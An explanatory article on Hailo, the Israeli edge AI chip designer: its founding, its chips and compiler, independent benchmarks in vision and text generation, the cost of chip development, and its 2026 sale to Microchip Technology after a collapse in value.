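# Hailo's sale to a US chipmaker: the July 2026 talks, their causes and their outcome

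## The July 2026 report and the company it concerned

Hailo is an Israeli company that designs chips for running artificial intelligence in cameras, cars, robots and other devices. On 15 July 2026 the Israeli business daily Globes reported that an unnamed Nasdaq-listed US chipmaker was in advanced talks to buy Hailo's business operations for "just tens of millions of dollars". The newspaper's sources expected the parties to sign within two weeks and Hailo's shareholders to write off their investment. Less than five years earlier, investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion.

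The Hebrew article in Globes is more specific about the price. Its wording means a low number of tens of millions, so a Hebrew reader would think of twenty or thirty million dollars and hardly of eighty. The English phrase could mean any of these amounts. Either way, the price would have been far below the $340 million that Hailo had raised over the years, according to a fact box beside the Hebrew text. A price of $30 million would have equaled about 9% of that sum, and a price of $90 million about 26%, before the repayment of any debts.

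Globes attributed all of this to unnamed sources. It did not disclose how many there were or whether they were connected to the buyer, the seller or neither, and Hailo did not respond. Hailo wanted to sell all its operations, but the parties were still considering a smaller deal for the intellectual property and some of the employees. Until they settled that, "tens of millions" may have been the most precise price anyone could give.

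Still, the report fitted what the public already knew. In April, regulatory filings by the automotive company Delek, one of Hailo's investors, had disclosed a plan to merge Hailo with a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises cash to merge with a private company and take it public. The plan valued Hailo at less than $500 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Edge AI chip startup Hailo to go public via SPAC merger* (2026). It fell through. In June Hailo laid off half of its staff and said it was considering "an acquisition or investment", according to Techtime's *Hailo Lays Off Half Its Workforce*. Even without Globes' sources, a sale at a poor price therefore looked likely.

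Microchip Technology, an Arizona chipmaker, announced on 24 July, nine days after the report, that it had signed an agreement to buy Hailo. This bore out what the sources had said about the kind of buyer and the timing, but the price remains unconfirmed. Microchip (2026) disclosed no terms, and Globes' *Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo* (2026) gave the price only as "a small amount". Hailo's peak valuation is also unconfirmed. The company did not disclose the valuation of its 2021 funding round, and the $1.13 billion in Globes' *Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo raises $136m* came from people close to it. There is no serious doubt that Hailo's value collapsed, but any exact percentage would rest on two figures from anonymous sources.

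### The company

Orr Danon, Avi Baum, Hadar Zeitlin and Rami Feig founded Hailo in Tel Aviv in February 2017. Feig drowned soon afterwards. By the time of the 2021 funding round, Danon was chief executive, Baum chief technology officer and Zeitlin chief business officer (Orbach, 2021, *New unicorn Hailo raises $136 million Series C for AI chips*). Baum is an engineer who had worked at Texas Instruments, according to Arm's short biography, *Avi Baum*. Globes lists a different Avi Baum, the chairman of the Israeli company Hilan, among Hailo's investors.

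The founders came from the technological units of Israeli military intelligence. Globes names in particular Unit 81, a secretive unit that builds equipment to order for the country's intelligence agencies. Shulman (2021), in *Unit 81*, reported a count by the newspaper Calcalist, which found that about 100 veterans who had served in the unit between 2003 and 2010 had founded 50 companies, which had raised at least $4 billion. The veterans hired and invested in one another. Hailo's first investor and long-time chairman, Zohar Zisapel, was a veteran of the unit, and Feig had been one of its best-known prizewinners.

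Such a background helps a young company find engineers and money, but does less to help it find customers. Hailo was unusual among Unit 81 companies in this respect. Shulman said the typical one earns income fairly early. Many of the firms on Calcalist's list sold cybersecurity software, which a small team can write and start selling within a year or two. A chip takes far longer. For about its first two years, Hailo employed only software engineers, Danon recalled in an interview on the company's website. They studied what neural networks need from a processor, and the company then designed its hardware to meet those needs.

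The founding idea was that AI would spread to ordinary devices much as it had spread to phones. By Danon's account, nobody still needed convincing by 2017 that neural networks were useful, and the remaining problem was to make them work in something small that uses little power. Danon named cars as the first market, where chips would help or replace the driver, and security cameras as the second. Orbach's article adds drones and household appliances. Danon told Orbach in October 2021 to expect significant income as early as 2022, with "the big leap" to follow in several years.

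Hailo had customers, but it is hard to tell how much they bought. Peddie (2026), in *Microchip acquires edge AI leader Hailo*, counted more than 100, mostly in industry and the car business. The first that Hailo named publicly was HP, which supplied cards with Hailo chips for shop checkout systems. Hailo also had a community of more than 10,000 developers, four fifths of whom worked with the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer popular with hobbyists. In late July, Globes reported only dozens of customers, most of them in East Asia and especially in China, and no significant revenue. The two descriptions can both be true, since a company that buys a few samples and one that builds a chip into a million cameras each count as one customer. Hailo had already claimed more than 100 customers in October 2021, so the published figure had barely changed in nearly five years.

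### Edge AI in a security camera

Hailo's business was edge AI, which means running AI models on the device that uses them instead of in a data center. The "edge" is the outer part of a network, where the cameras, cars and machines are.

For a camera above a warehouse door to raise an alarm when a person comes in at night, someone must first train a model to recognize people. Engineers give a neural network, essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers, many pictures in which someone has marked where the people are. A training program gradually changes the numbers until the network's answers match the marks. This takes a lot of computing power and usually happens in a data center. Afterwards the numbers stay fixed, and the finished model is a file that engineers can copy to any number of cameras.

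Using the finished model is called inference. The camera takes a picture, perhaps 30 times a second. A processor multiplies the picture's brightness values by the model's numbers and adds up the results. It passes the sums to the next layer of the network and repeats the process through dozens of layers. The last layer produces a few numbers, which give the position of a rectangle in the picture and a score for how likely it is to contain a person. If the score is above a set threshold, the alarm goes off.

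The camera can send its video over the network to a data center, where a server runs the model, or it can run the model itself and send only a short message saying that there is a person at the door. Hailo focused on inference in the camera.

One reason to do the computing on the device is delay. If the trip to a data center and back took a tenth of a second, nobody would notice at the warehouse door, but a car at 100 kilometers an hour would travel almost three meters in that time. The car may also lose its connection in a tunnel. For both reasons, a driver-assistance system needs its computing on board.

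Bandwidth matters more for cameras. A video stream of 4 megabits per second, a plausible figure for one high-definition camera, adds up to about 43 gigabytes a day. A site with a thousand such cameras would have to carry 4 gigabits per second continuously, and nearly all of that video would show nothing happening. A message reporting that a camera has detected a person takes up a few hundred bytes. Hailo used this argument to sell its Hailo-15 camera chip. In an announcement that TechPowerUp republished, the company promised owners of large camera networks lower total costs because they would send less video and pay for less cloud processing. The arithmetic behind this sales claim is sound wherever the owner would otherwise have to transmit and analyze all the video.

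The same announcement promised better privacy, because the camera can make people unrecognizable before any picture leaves it. This depends on what the owner wants the camera to do. Biometric Update's *Hailo’s $120M series C to fuel development for biometric applications* reports that the company's chips were also used for facial recognition, and a camera that sends out the names of the people it has seen does little to protect their privacy, even if the video never leaves it.

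Edge computing saves a battery-powered camera the energy of transmitting video by radio all day, but the camera then has to use energy for the computing. Danon said the AI processor in a smart camera can use at most 2 to 3 watts, less than many LED light bulbs. Some cameras cannot draw more from their power supply. Others sit in dusty or vibrating places where a fan would fail, so they must shed all their heat through the housing. Danon argued that most processors can do very little with so little power.

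An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that does the arithmetic of neural networks faster and with less energy than a general processor. A general processor has to run any program, including programs whose next step depends on the result of the last one, and it uses much of its circuitry and energy for that flexibility. Inference consists mostly of multiplications and additions in an order that engineers know in advance, so an accelerator can devote more of its area to simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. Hailo's designs were more specialized still, mainly in how they moved data around the chip.

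Edge AI has drawbacks. A thousand cameras need a thousand accelerators, most of which have little to analyze at night, whereas a server in a data center can divide its time among many cameras. The owner also has to buy the chips before seeing any savings. A power budget of two or three watts limits how large a model the camera can run, and when a better model needs a faster chip, someone has to replace the camera. A data center can switch to the better model overnight. Device makers therefore have good reason to add an accelerator where there is a lot of video and connections are slow or expensive, but much less reason elsewhere. Hailo's revenue depended on how many devices met those conditions, and how soon.

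Hailo was a fabless company, meaning that it designed chips and paid an outside factory, called a foundry, to make them. This spared it the cost of building a factory, but it still needed to know how chips are made, and its team, which had begun with software, had gaps in that knowledge. According to the Belgian research center imec, one of Hailo's first difficulties was finding a partner for design and manufacturing, a role that imec's own chip-development division took on. A fabless company must also accept the foundry's prices. Globes reports that these rose in Taiwan in recent years as demand for AI processors soared, which added to the pressure on Hailo's costs.

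### Timeline, 2017–2026

- **February 2017:** Danon, Baum, Zeitlin and Feig found Hailo in Tel Aviv.
- **May 2019:** Hailo presents its first AI accelerator, the Hailo-8.
- **March 2020:** Hailo raises $60 million.
- **October 2021:** Hailo raises $136 million at a reported valuation of $1.13 billion.
- **March 2023:** Hailo launches the Hailo-15, a processor for smart cameras.
- **April 2024:** Hailo raises another $120 million and launches the Hailo-10, for generative AI on devices.
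- **January 2026:** Hailo lays off nearly 10% of its staff and takes an emergency loan.
- **April 2026:** Hailo signs a memorandum of understanding for the SPAC merger, according to Globes' *Hailo lays off 50% of workforce* (2026).
- **June 2026:** With the merger off, Hailo lays off half of its staff.
- **15 July 2026:** Globes reports the talks with a US chipmaker.
- **24 July 2026:** Microchip announces that it has signed an agreement to buy Hailo.
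- **21 September 2026:** Microchip (2026) announces that it has completed the purchase.

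## How Hailo's chips run neural networks

The arithmetic in a neural network uses little energy. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers is tiny, and the signals inside it travel only a few thousandths of a millimeter. To fetch the same two numbers from a separate memory chip, signals have to leave one chip, charge wires that may be centimeters long and enter another. The memory chip also has to activate a whole row of storage cells to read a few bytes. According to *eIQ Neutron* (2025), a paper on another edge accelerator, moving data to and from outside memory can take orders of magnitude more energy and time than the arithmetic.

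ResNet-50, a network that engineers use as a standard test for chips, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It has about 25.5 million adjustable numbers, or weights, which take up about 25.5 megabytes at 8 bits each. A processor that fetched all the weights for every picture and handled 1,000 pictures a second would have to move about 25.5 gigabytes a second, not counting the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. A server can reduce this traffic by processing dozens of pictures together and fetching each weight once per batch, but a camera that has to raise an alarm at once cannot wait for dozens of pictures.

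Hailo tried to eliminate data traffic between the chip and external memory by keeping the weights and intermediate results on the chip, close to the arithmetic units that use them. Its first chip, the Hailo-8, needs no external memory, according to a company brochure (Hailo, 2020).

### From a trained model to a working chip

Many processors run a network one layer at a time. They load the first layer's weights, compute and store the results, then load the second layer's weights into the same arithmetic units. Hailo instead laid the whole network out across the chip, which engineers call a dataflow design. In Vision Systems Design's *Deep learning chip enables efficient embedded device processing*, Baum described computing, memory and control blocks spread over the device. Software allocates these blocks to the different layers. The weights stay in place while the picture data moves past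 them.

Hailo's Dataflow Compiler, which runs on an engineer's own computer, does this allocation. According to RidgeRun's *Hailo Dataflow Compiler*, it accepts models from common tools such as TensorFlow and translates them into Hailo's own description of the network. The compiler rejects any network that contains an operation the chip cannot perform.

The compiler then quantizes the model, which means it stores the numbers in fewer bits. Training commonly uses 32 bits per number, and the Hailo-8 computes mostly with 8. Suppose the results of one layer range from 0 to 6. Eight bits can represent 256 values, so the compiler can space them about 0.024 apart, and a result of 1.3 is rounded to 1.294. Four bits can represent only 16 values, spaced 0.4 apart, so 1.3 is rounded to 1.2.

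The compiler runs sample pictures through the network to find the range for each layer. A few unusually large results can stretch the range and make every step coarser, so cutting them off is sometimes better. A poor choice of range can reduce accuracy by as much as 10%, according to *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (Baltieri and Peruzzi, 2026), a comparison of accelerators by Covision Lab in Italy.

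Precision can also vary within a network. Hailo's recommended settings for ResNet-50 store three layers in 4 bits, which saves memory. For a network that locates people's joints, the recommended settings use 16 bits for the outputs that give their positions. *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists these settings for the Hailo-8.

Next, the compiler assigns each layer some arithmetic units, enough memory for its weights and a connection to the layer that follows. The slowest layer limits the speed of the whole network, so a layer with four times as many multiplications as its neighbor should get about four times as many units. The compiler writes this plan and the quantized weights into a single file. HailoRT, a program on the device's main processor, loads the file onto the chip, sends in pictures and reads the results.

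The chip then works like an assembly line. Once the first layer has passed on its results, it can start on the next picture while later layers work on the previous one. In tests by Baltieri and Peruzzi, a picture took 5.02 milliseconds to get through ResNet-50 on a Hailo-8. At that speed, the chip would have processed 199 pictures a second if it had finished each one before starting the next. It processed 771, so on average there were almost four pictures on the chip at once.

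### When a network does not fit

All this works only if the network fits into the chip's memory. If it does not, the compiler splits the network into parts, and the chip loads and runs one part at a time, replacing each with the next. The Hailo-8 has no memory chip of its own, so the parts are stored in the main processor's memory and have to cross the connection between the two chips. This brings back the traffic that Hailo designed the chip to avoid.

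ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, has 1.7 times as many weights and does not fit on the chip. Baltieri and Peruzzi measured it at 112 pictures a second, about a seventh of the speed of ResNet-50. The chip also no longer worked on several pictures at once. Each picture took 7.17 milliseconds, so at 112 pictures a second the chip held an average of only 0.8 pictures.

Running several pictures through each part of the network before loading the next part reduces the loading time per picture. In Hailo's published results for the Hailo-15H, a later chip, the larger EfficientNet-L processed 126 pictures a second when they came singly and 234 when they came in groups of eight. The small EfficientNet-Lite0 processed 2,215 a second either way, as expected of a network that fits on the chip. But a camera taking 30 pictures a second needs about a quarter of a second to collect eight, which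 delays its reaction by that much. A device maker could also link several Hailo-8 chips, but had to pay for each one.

### The product families

The Hailo-8 is a pure accelerator that device makers install next to another company's main processor. The Hailo-8L is a version with half the peak speed.

The Hailo-15 is a system on chip (SoC), meaning that it combines an accelerator with general processors and other functions, in this case those of a camera. It turns the sensor's raw signal into a clean picture, including in poor light, and encodes the video for storage or transmission. A camera maker can build the whole product around it, but has to replace its existing main processor and adapt the software written for the old one, which is a much bigger decision than adding an accelerator.

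With the Hailo-10H, the company returned to the pure accelerator, this time for generative AI, which writes text or describes pictures. Generative models are far too large for the chip's own memory, so Hailo added a direct connection to separate memory chips.

| Chip | Type | Peak speed | Memory | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hailo-8 | Accelerator | 26 TOPS at 8 bits | On the chip only | Vision |
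| Hailo-8L | Accelerator | 13 TOPS at 8 bits | On the chip only | Vision |
| Hailo-15M and 15H | SoC | 11 and 20 TOPS | Separate memory chips | Smart cameras |
| Hailo-10H | Accelerator | 40 TOPS at 4 bits, 20 at 8 bits | Separate memory chips | Generative AI |

TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, is a theoretical peak that a chip would reach only if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time. It also depends on the precision of the numbers. The Hailo-10H's 40 TOPS is for 4-bit numbers, so it isn't directly comparable with the Hailo-8's 26. At 8 bits, the newer chip is slower on paper. Hailo gives the typical power of both chips as 2.5 watts.

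The families also use different branches of Hailo's compiler and model collection, one for the Hailo-8 and 8L and another for the Hailo-10 and Hailo-15. Customers who change families have to recompile their models, and a company of Hailo's size had to maintain both branches.

### The Raspberry Pi boards

Most of Hailo's developer community came to its technology through the Raspberry Pi. The computer's maker first sold an AI Kit with a Hailo-8L and demonstration models. Users soon wanted to retrain those models or run their own, and Raspberry Pi later announced that Hailo had released the compiler to them. Raspberry Pi has since replaced the kit with the AI HAT+, an add-on board for the Raspberry Pi 5 that comes with a Hailo-8L or a Hailo-8.

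The AI HAT+ 2 followed in January 2026, with a Hailo-10H and 8 gigabytes of memory. According to Raspberry Pi's *AI HAT+*, it can run language models and vision-language models with up to about 6 billion weights. The older boards cannot run either kind. CNX Software's *Raspberry Pi AI HAT+ 2 review* (2026) noted that the new board should perform about as well on ordinary vision tasks as the old one with the Hailo-8.

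The Pi is a cheap way to try a Hailo chip, but not a good way to see its full speed. In *YOLOv8n real performance didn't expected from Hailo Model Zoo documentation*, a post on Hailo's forum, a user with a Hailo-8L reported that an object-detection network processed 62 pictures a second, compared with the 182 Hailo had published. With pictures processed in groups of eight, the user got 121 a second instead of 464.

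In *Benchmark performance differs from Hailo Model Zoo results on Raspberry Pi 5*, someone replied to minjoo_kim that the connection between the two chips caused the difference. Hailo's test computer had two data lanes and the Pi has one, which explains a factor of two at most. According to Tom's Hardware, the user also has to switch on the Pi's faster connection mode by hand. Without it, the Pi would have had only a quarter of the test computer's bandwidth, which could explain both results.

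### Performance in vision

Hailo's main claim for the Hailo-8 is the title of its product page, *The World's Best Performing AI Processor for Edge Devices*. A first check is to compare the chip's reported speed with its peak of 26 trillion operations a second. Hailo counts 6.98 billion operations per picture for its version of ResNet-50, treating each multiplication and each addition as one operation. At peak speed, the Hailo-8 could therefore process at most 3,725 pictures a second. Hailo reports 1,372, or 37% of that maximum.

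No chip gets close to 100% of its peak speed on a real network, because layers differ in size and some arithmetic units are always idle. Combining the two headline figures would mislead a buyer. Dividing 26 TOPS by the typical 2.5 watts gives about 10 trillion operations per second per watt, but in the ResNet-50 test the chip performed 9.6 trillion operations per second at 3.6 watts, or 2.7 trillion per watt. The chip drew more than 2.5 watts on all six networks on the page, ranging from 3.0 to 5.6.

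Baltieri and Peruzzi measured 771 pictures a second for ResNet-50, 44% below Hailo's figure. They suspected that a difference between versions of the network was the cause but could not confirm it. A version from the industry benchmark MLPerf needs 8.2 billion operations per picture (Texas Instruments, 2022). If the testers used a version that heavy, the chip would have reached 24% of its peak. The heavier version would explain a slowdown of about 15%, so something else must have contributed.

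They also reported 4,625 pictures a second with six streams at once. That cannot be right, because even the lighter version of ResNet-50 would need 32 trillion operations a second at that rate, more than the chip's theoretical maximum.

The Hailo-8's speed of 771 pictures a second still compares well. In the same test, the Metis chip from the Dutch company Axelera processed 516 pictures a second and the Sakura II from Japan's EdgeCortix 507, although their peak speeds are 214 and 60 TOPS. A single stream of pictures probably does not use such large chips fully, so they may be faster with several streams. An Nvidia RTX A5000, a workstation graphics card, processed 2,844 pictures a second, but its power rating is 230 watts. At full power, that is about 12 pictures a second per watt. The Hailo-8 would have processed about 138 per watt even at 5.6 watts, the highest power figure on Hailo's page.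 These figures leave out the power used by the computer that each device needs.

However, the graphics card ran all twelve networks in the comparison, while the Hailo-8 ran only eight. The four that failed included EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3-Small, both designed to be small enough for devices with limited computing power. They probably failed because they contain operations the chip does not support. An engineer can often replace such operations and retrain the network, but that takes time and skill. Qualcomm's IQ-9075, an SoC for industrial devices, ran all twelve without such work and processed 1,148 pictures a second with ResNet-50.

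Quantization can make a neural network's answers worse, so Jo and colleagues, a group of Korean researchers, measured accuracy as well as speed. They connected a Hailo-8, a Hailo-10H and the DX-M1 from the Korean company DeepX to the same small Nvidia computer, and used each maker's recommended software. The DX-M1 has a peak of 25 TOPS, almost the same as the Hailo-8's.

Their test closest to the warehouse camera used YOLOv5m, a network that finds objects and draws rectangles around them. The Hailo-8 took 28 milliseconds from loading the picture to producing the answer, the Hailo-10H took 34 and the DX-M1 took 54. But the Hailo-8's accuracy score fell from 45.2 at full precision to 39.2, while the DX-M1 scored 43.7. With the researchers' own software around the chip and different settings, the Hailo-8 scored 43.3 and took 43 milliseconds. That made it nearly as accurate as the DX-M1 and still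 faster, though by much less.

The Hailo chips were less accurate at locating people's joints. They were again faster than DeepX's DX-M1, but their scores fell from 59.4 to between 48 and 52, depending on the settings, while the DX-M1 stayed above 58. That loss may matter in a device that detects falls. When the chips classified whole images with ResNet-50, quantization lowered the Hailo chips' scores by about one point or less, but the DX-M1 was the fastest of the three.

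Neither of these tests measured power, but *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) did. It put a Hailo-8L on a Raspberry Pi 5 to an unusual use, helping to train a network on the device, while the Pi's own processor did the steps that the accelerator could not. Training ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, this way took 6.0 milliseconds per picture. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, took 13.7 milliseconds and used 3.3 times as much energy. The advantage depended on the network, and with MobileNetV3 the Pi's processor had so much work to do that it slowed the whole process.

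For vision, the praise was largely deserved. Seven years after Hailo presented it, the Hailo-8 could still beat a rival with nearly the same peak speed at finding objects, while using a few watts. Baltieri and Peruzzi also found its software well designed. "World's best" is an overstatement, because the chip could not run a third of the networks in one test and lost a lot of accuracy in another. A camera maker that had chosen a supported network and checked its accuracy would have had little to complain about.

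### Performance in text generation

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The processor has to run the whole network to choose each token, and it needs that token before it can start on the next, so it has to read nearly all the weights again for every token.

This is where language differs most from vision. ResNet-50 uses each weight about 137 times per picture, on average, because it applies the same small filters all over the picture. One trip to memory therefore pays for a lot of arithmetic. A language model that is answering a single user needs each weight only once per token. Its speed has a simple upper limit:

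tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A reply to XUBIN_GUO in *What is the bandwidth between Hailo-10H and DDR4?* gives the Hailo-10H's memory speed as up to 4,266 million transfers a second, each carrying 32 bits (4 bytes). That is about 17 gigabytes a second in theory. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 1.5 billion weights, which take up 0.75 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Reading all the weights for each token limits the chip to about 23 tokens a second. The processor also reads stored data about the earlier text, but for a text of some 800 tokens this adds only about 3% to the data read.

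Doubling the chip's peak speed would not produce text any faster. A token takes roughly 3 billion operations, so even 20 TOPS would be enough for more than 6,000 tokens a second.

In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues measured 6.9 tokens a second with this model on a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H, almost the same as Hailo's own figure. They attributed the speed to memory bandwidth, but that can be only part of the reason, since 6.9 tokens a second is only 30% of the limit that bandwidth sets. They also mention that the Pi's processor handles some of the layers and that the software has to start the chip again for every token. These delays probably explain much of the gap.

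Another test points to the software. Renney, Trad and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud to Edge*, ran several models on the AI HAT+ 2. Four of them had 1.5 billion weights, so memory bandwidth set about the same speed limit for each. The fastest reached 6.3 tokens a second, and the others a little over 4, 2.1 and 1.5. If memory bandwidth had been the main obstacle, their speeds should have been similar.

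The table shows both groups' results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, mainly at 4 bits. Renney and colleagues' figures are for the version tuned to follow instructions, which was the fastest of their four on the Hailo board.

| Hardware | Tokens per second | Power | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 6.9 | See below | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 6.3 | About 6 W, whole device | Renney and colleagues |
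| M5Stack LLM module | 2.6 | About 1.4 W, whole device | Renney and colleagues |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super | 9.1 | 12–13 W, whole device | Renney and colleagues |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 10.4 | No comparable figure | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| iPhone 16 Pro, when hot | 23.7 | No comparable figure | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Laptop with Nvidia RTX 4050 | 131.7 | 34 W, graphics processor only | Tummalapalli and colleagues |

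Tummalapalli and colleagues report that the whole Raspberry Pi with the Hailo-10H drew 1.87 watts, and conclude that it used about as much energy per token as the laptop's graphics processor. But they also report that the Pi draws about 3.5 watts when idle, so their instrument must have missed part of the consumption. Their finding that its speed stayed constant is more reliable. The speed varied by less than 0.1% over 19 runs, while the iPhone lost about 40% of its peak speed as it heated up.

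The 6 watts that Renney and colleagues measured is plausible. By their figures, the Hailo board used modestly less energy with this model than the Jetson's graphics processor, at 0.88 joules per token against 1.17. With Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion weights, the Hailo board used 5.5 joules per token against the Jetson's 1.7 and was much slower, generating 1.0 tokens a second against 6.3.

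For a buyer of the AI HAT+ 2, the more important alternative was the Raspberry Pi's own processor, which they already had. The two tests comparing them contradict each other. Renney and colleagues measured only about 0.3 tokens a second on the Pi alone, which made the accelerator look about 20 times faster. Geerling, in *Raspberry Pi's new AI HAT adds 8GB of RAM for local LLMs*, ran every language model Hailo had released and found that the Pi's processor was clearly faster, with the Hailo-10H coming close on only one model.

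Geerling's result is more credible. The Pi and the board have the same kind of memory, so the limit on their speed should be similar, and 0.3 tokens a second would be little more than 1% of it. Raspberry Pi, which sells the board and has no reason to overstate the speed of the Pi's processor here, reports that the processor takes 2.0 seconds to read a 96-token prompt and produce the first token of an answer. In the test by Renney's group, it took more than 26 seconds with a one-sentence prompt. *An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers* (2025) also rates the Pi 5 as capable of running small and medium-sized language models on its own. Something probably slowed down the Pi in the test by Renney's group. The group's finding that the accelerator cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 40 depends on the same measurements, so it is doubtful too.

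The Hailo-10H is faster than the Pi before the first token appears. A processor can work on all the tokens of a prompt together, so it reads each weight from memory once and uses it many times, as in vision. With the same 96-token prompt, the Hailo-10H needed 0.32 seconds, about a sixth of the Pi's time. This lead disappears in a long answer. If the Pi's processor generated tokens just 20% faster than the accelerator's 6.9 a second, it would catch up after about 70 tokens, or a few sentences.

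Hailo acknowledged this after the board came out, in *Bringing On-device Generative AI to the PI*. It recommended the board for work that needs a lot of computing at the start, not for tasks that spend most of their time generating text. Hailo also argued that the accelerator leaves the Pi's processor free for other work. That helps a robot that has to steer while it interprets a command, but it is a much narrower reason to buy the chip than "generative AI on the edge".

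The Hailo-10H may be best suited to models that combine vision and language. Qwen2-VL-2B, one of the models in *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), uses 675 million of its roughly 2.2 billion weights to interpret the picture before it produces any text. This step suits the accelerator because it requires a lot of computation. A security camera could make good use of it to report, in one short sentence, that a man has left a bag by the door. Most buyers of the AI HAT+ 2 would have done as well or better running a chatbot on the Raspberry Pi alone.

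## What it costs to develop and sell an edge AI chip

A chip company pays for most of its work before it can sell anything. Globes put the cost of each new generation of chips at tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, spread over years of design, simulation, manufacturing and testing. Hailo did not publish what it spent on each stage, but the money it had raised by certain dates gives a rough idea of what it spent on its first chip, the Hailo-8.

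### From an idea to the first samples

Engineers first design the chip's architecture, deciding how many arithmetic units and how much memory it needs, and how data should travel between them. They then describe the circuits in a specialized programming language and simulate them on ordinary computers. Simulation takes a lot of expensive engineering time, but a mistake found at this stage takes only time to correct. Correcting the same mistake in a finished chip can cost millions of dollars and take several months.

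Hailo licensed some of its chip's circuits from other companies. Arteris IP supplied the network that carries data between the parts of the chip, and Arm supplied a small general-purpose processor. The Hailo-15 needed more outside designs, including four larger Arm processors and a signal processor from Cadence, according to Joshi's *Hailo Releases Second-Generation Chip*.

In 2018, before it had anything to sell, Hailo avoided license fees by building a prototype under an Arm program that charged nothing upfront. Hailo says in Arm's *For Hailo, Design Flexibility Is Make or Break* that the prototype helped it raise $16 million. Hailo was therefore working on hardware within two years of its founding, so Danon's recollection that it employed only software engineers for about that long is probably a simplification.

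The next step is physical design, in which engineers place the circuits on the chip and run the wires between them. Hailo wanted circuits to fill 90% of the available area, according to *Hailo pushes utilization boundaries during physical implementation*, a blog post by Siemens, which supplied the design software. Packing circuits densely makes a chip smaller and therefore cheaper, because more chips fit on a wafer, the silicon disc on which the foundry makes them. But it also leaves little room for wires, and Hailo's many memory blocks were already in the way. After the last corrections, the engineers send the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

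The foundry then makes the masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. A set for an advanced manufacturing process typically costs millions of dollars and can't be used for any other chip. The first wafers provide test chips, which the engineers measure and run for weeks or months. If they find a serious error, the company has to pay for new masks and wait for new wafers.

Hailo reached its first samples fairly cheaply. When it presented the Hailo-8 in May 2019, it had raised $26.5 million in venture capital and selected customers were trying out samples, according to The Next Platform's *Startup Claims Performance Leadership With New AI Edge Chip*. *Details of Hailo AI Edge Accelerator Emerge* (Ward-Foxton, 2019) reported that the company had about 60 employees and had gone from concept to product in less than two years. The first samples therefore cost roughly $26.5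 million at most, near the bottom of the range in Globes.

In March 2020 Hailo raised another $60 million, more than twice what it had raised before, to speed up development of the same chip. By then customers had been testing samples for over a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hailo Raises $60 Million for 26 TOPS Edge AI Chip*, but Hailo was still preparing to ship the product.

### From samples to volume orders

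Much of the remaining work was on software. Hailo wrote in its article for Arm that most customers first encountered the product through its software and expected everything to work out of the box. So before it had significant sales, the company needed a compiler, ready-made models and engineers to help customers. It also worried about first impressions, because potential customers knew its competitors far better.

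A maker of warehouse cameras might begin by buying a few sample chips. Its engineers compile their neural network for the chip, check that it still recognizes people accurately, and measure how hot the chip gets inside the camera housing. If they are satisfied, they design a circuit board around the chip and adapt the camera's software. The chip company's engineers answer questions throughout, and the company usually earns little more than the price of the samples for this work.

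When the camera maker commits to using the chip, the industry calls it a design win. The chip company has not yet earned much money at this point, because the camera maker still has to finish the product, get it certified, set up production and find buyers. It orders chips in volume only when it expects to build cameras in volume, which may never happen if the camera sells badly.

Getting a chip into cars takes especially long because carmakers want to avoid risk and a chip for a driver-assistance system has to meet safety standards. In 2020 Hailo was seeking a rating of ASIL-B for the Hailo-8, the second-lowest of the car industry's four safety levels. It later won a place in a computer for automated driving from iMotion, a Chinese supplier. In its announcement of that deal, included in Techtime's *Microchip to Acquire Hailo*, Hailo said that a carmaker would start mass production later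 the same year. Hailo's sales then depended on iMotion, the carmaker and the people who bought its cars.

HP, another well-known customer, chose the Hailo-10H, but that did not guarantee a large order. HP intended its accelerator card for workstations and business computers as well as checkout systems, according to CRN's *Nvidia Rival Hailo Launches GenAI Chip For Edge Devices*. The card is an add-on, so HP could sell many computers without selling any Hailo chips.

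Peddie notes that a chip can remain in a factory or aircraft for 10 to 20 years after a design win. For a company like Microchip, which keeps products on sale for decades, that means a long series of orders at little extra cost. But a startup has to survive until the orders arrive. In October 2021, more than four years after its founding, Hailo still had no significant income.

By then the company was also paying for its next chips. Danon told Fierce Electronics for *Hailo SoC ups edge AI processing game for smart cameras* that the Hailo-15 used some of the Hailo-8's technology. But the new chip needed its own layout, masks, tests and video software, and customers had to evaluate it from the beginning. It was available only as samples when Hailo launched it in March 2023, and production was due in the second half of that year.

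The Hailo-10 took longer. According to Hailo, it launched the chip in April 2024 and opened orders for the Hailo-10H in July 2025. During those 15 months, the company had to pay the engineers finishing the chip and rely on older products for any income.

Hailo could have saved money by skipping a chip generation, but its customers' needs were changing. The Hailo-8 cannot run language models, so if Hailo had sold only that chip, it would have had no product for device makers that wanted to run them.

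### How many chips Hailo needed to sell

A chip company breaks even when its sales cover both the cost of making the chips and everything else it spends. The number it has to sell is:

units per year = yearly fixed cost ÷ (price per unit − cost per unit)

Fixed costs, such as salaries, design software, offices and work on the next chip, stay about the same whether the company sells a thousand chips or a million. The unit cost covers manufacturing, packaging and testing. The margin on each chip, which is its price minus its unit cost, goes towards the fixed costs.

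Hailo did not publish its fixed costs or its margin per chip, so any calculation has to assume them. With fixed costs of $60 million a year and a margin of $20 per chip, it would have needed to sell 3 million chips a year to break even. Hailo said in June 2026 that it had sold more than 500,000 processors to date, according to *Hailo Lays Off Half Its Workforce as It Seeks a Buyer* (Schwiger, 2026). That total, reached some seven years after the first samples, is about a sixth of what the example requires in a single year.

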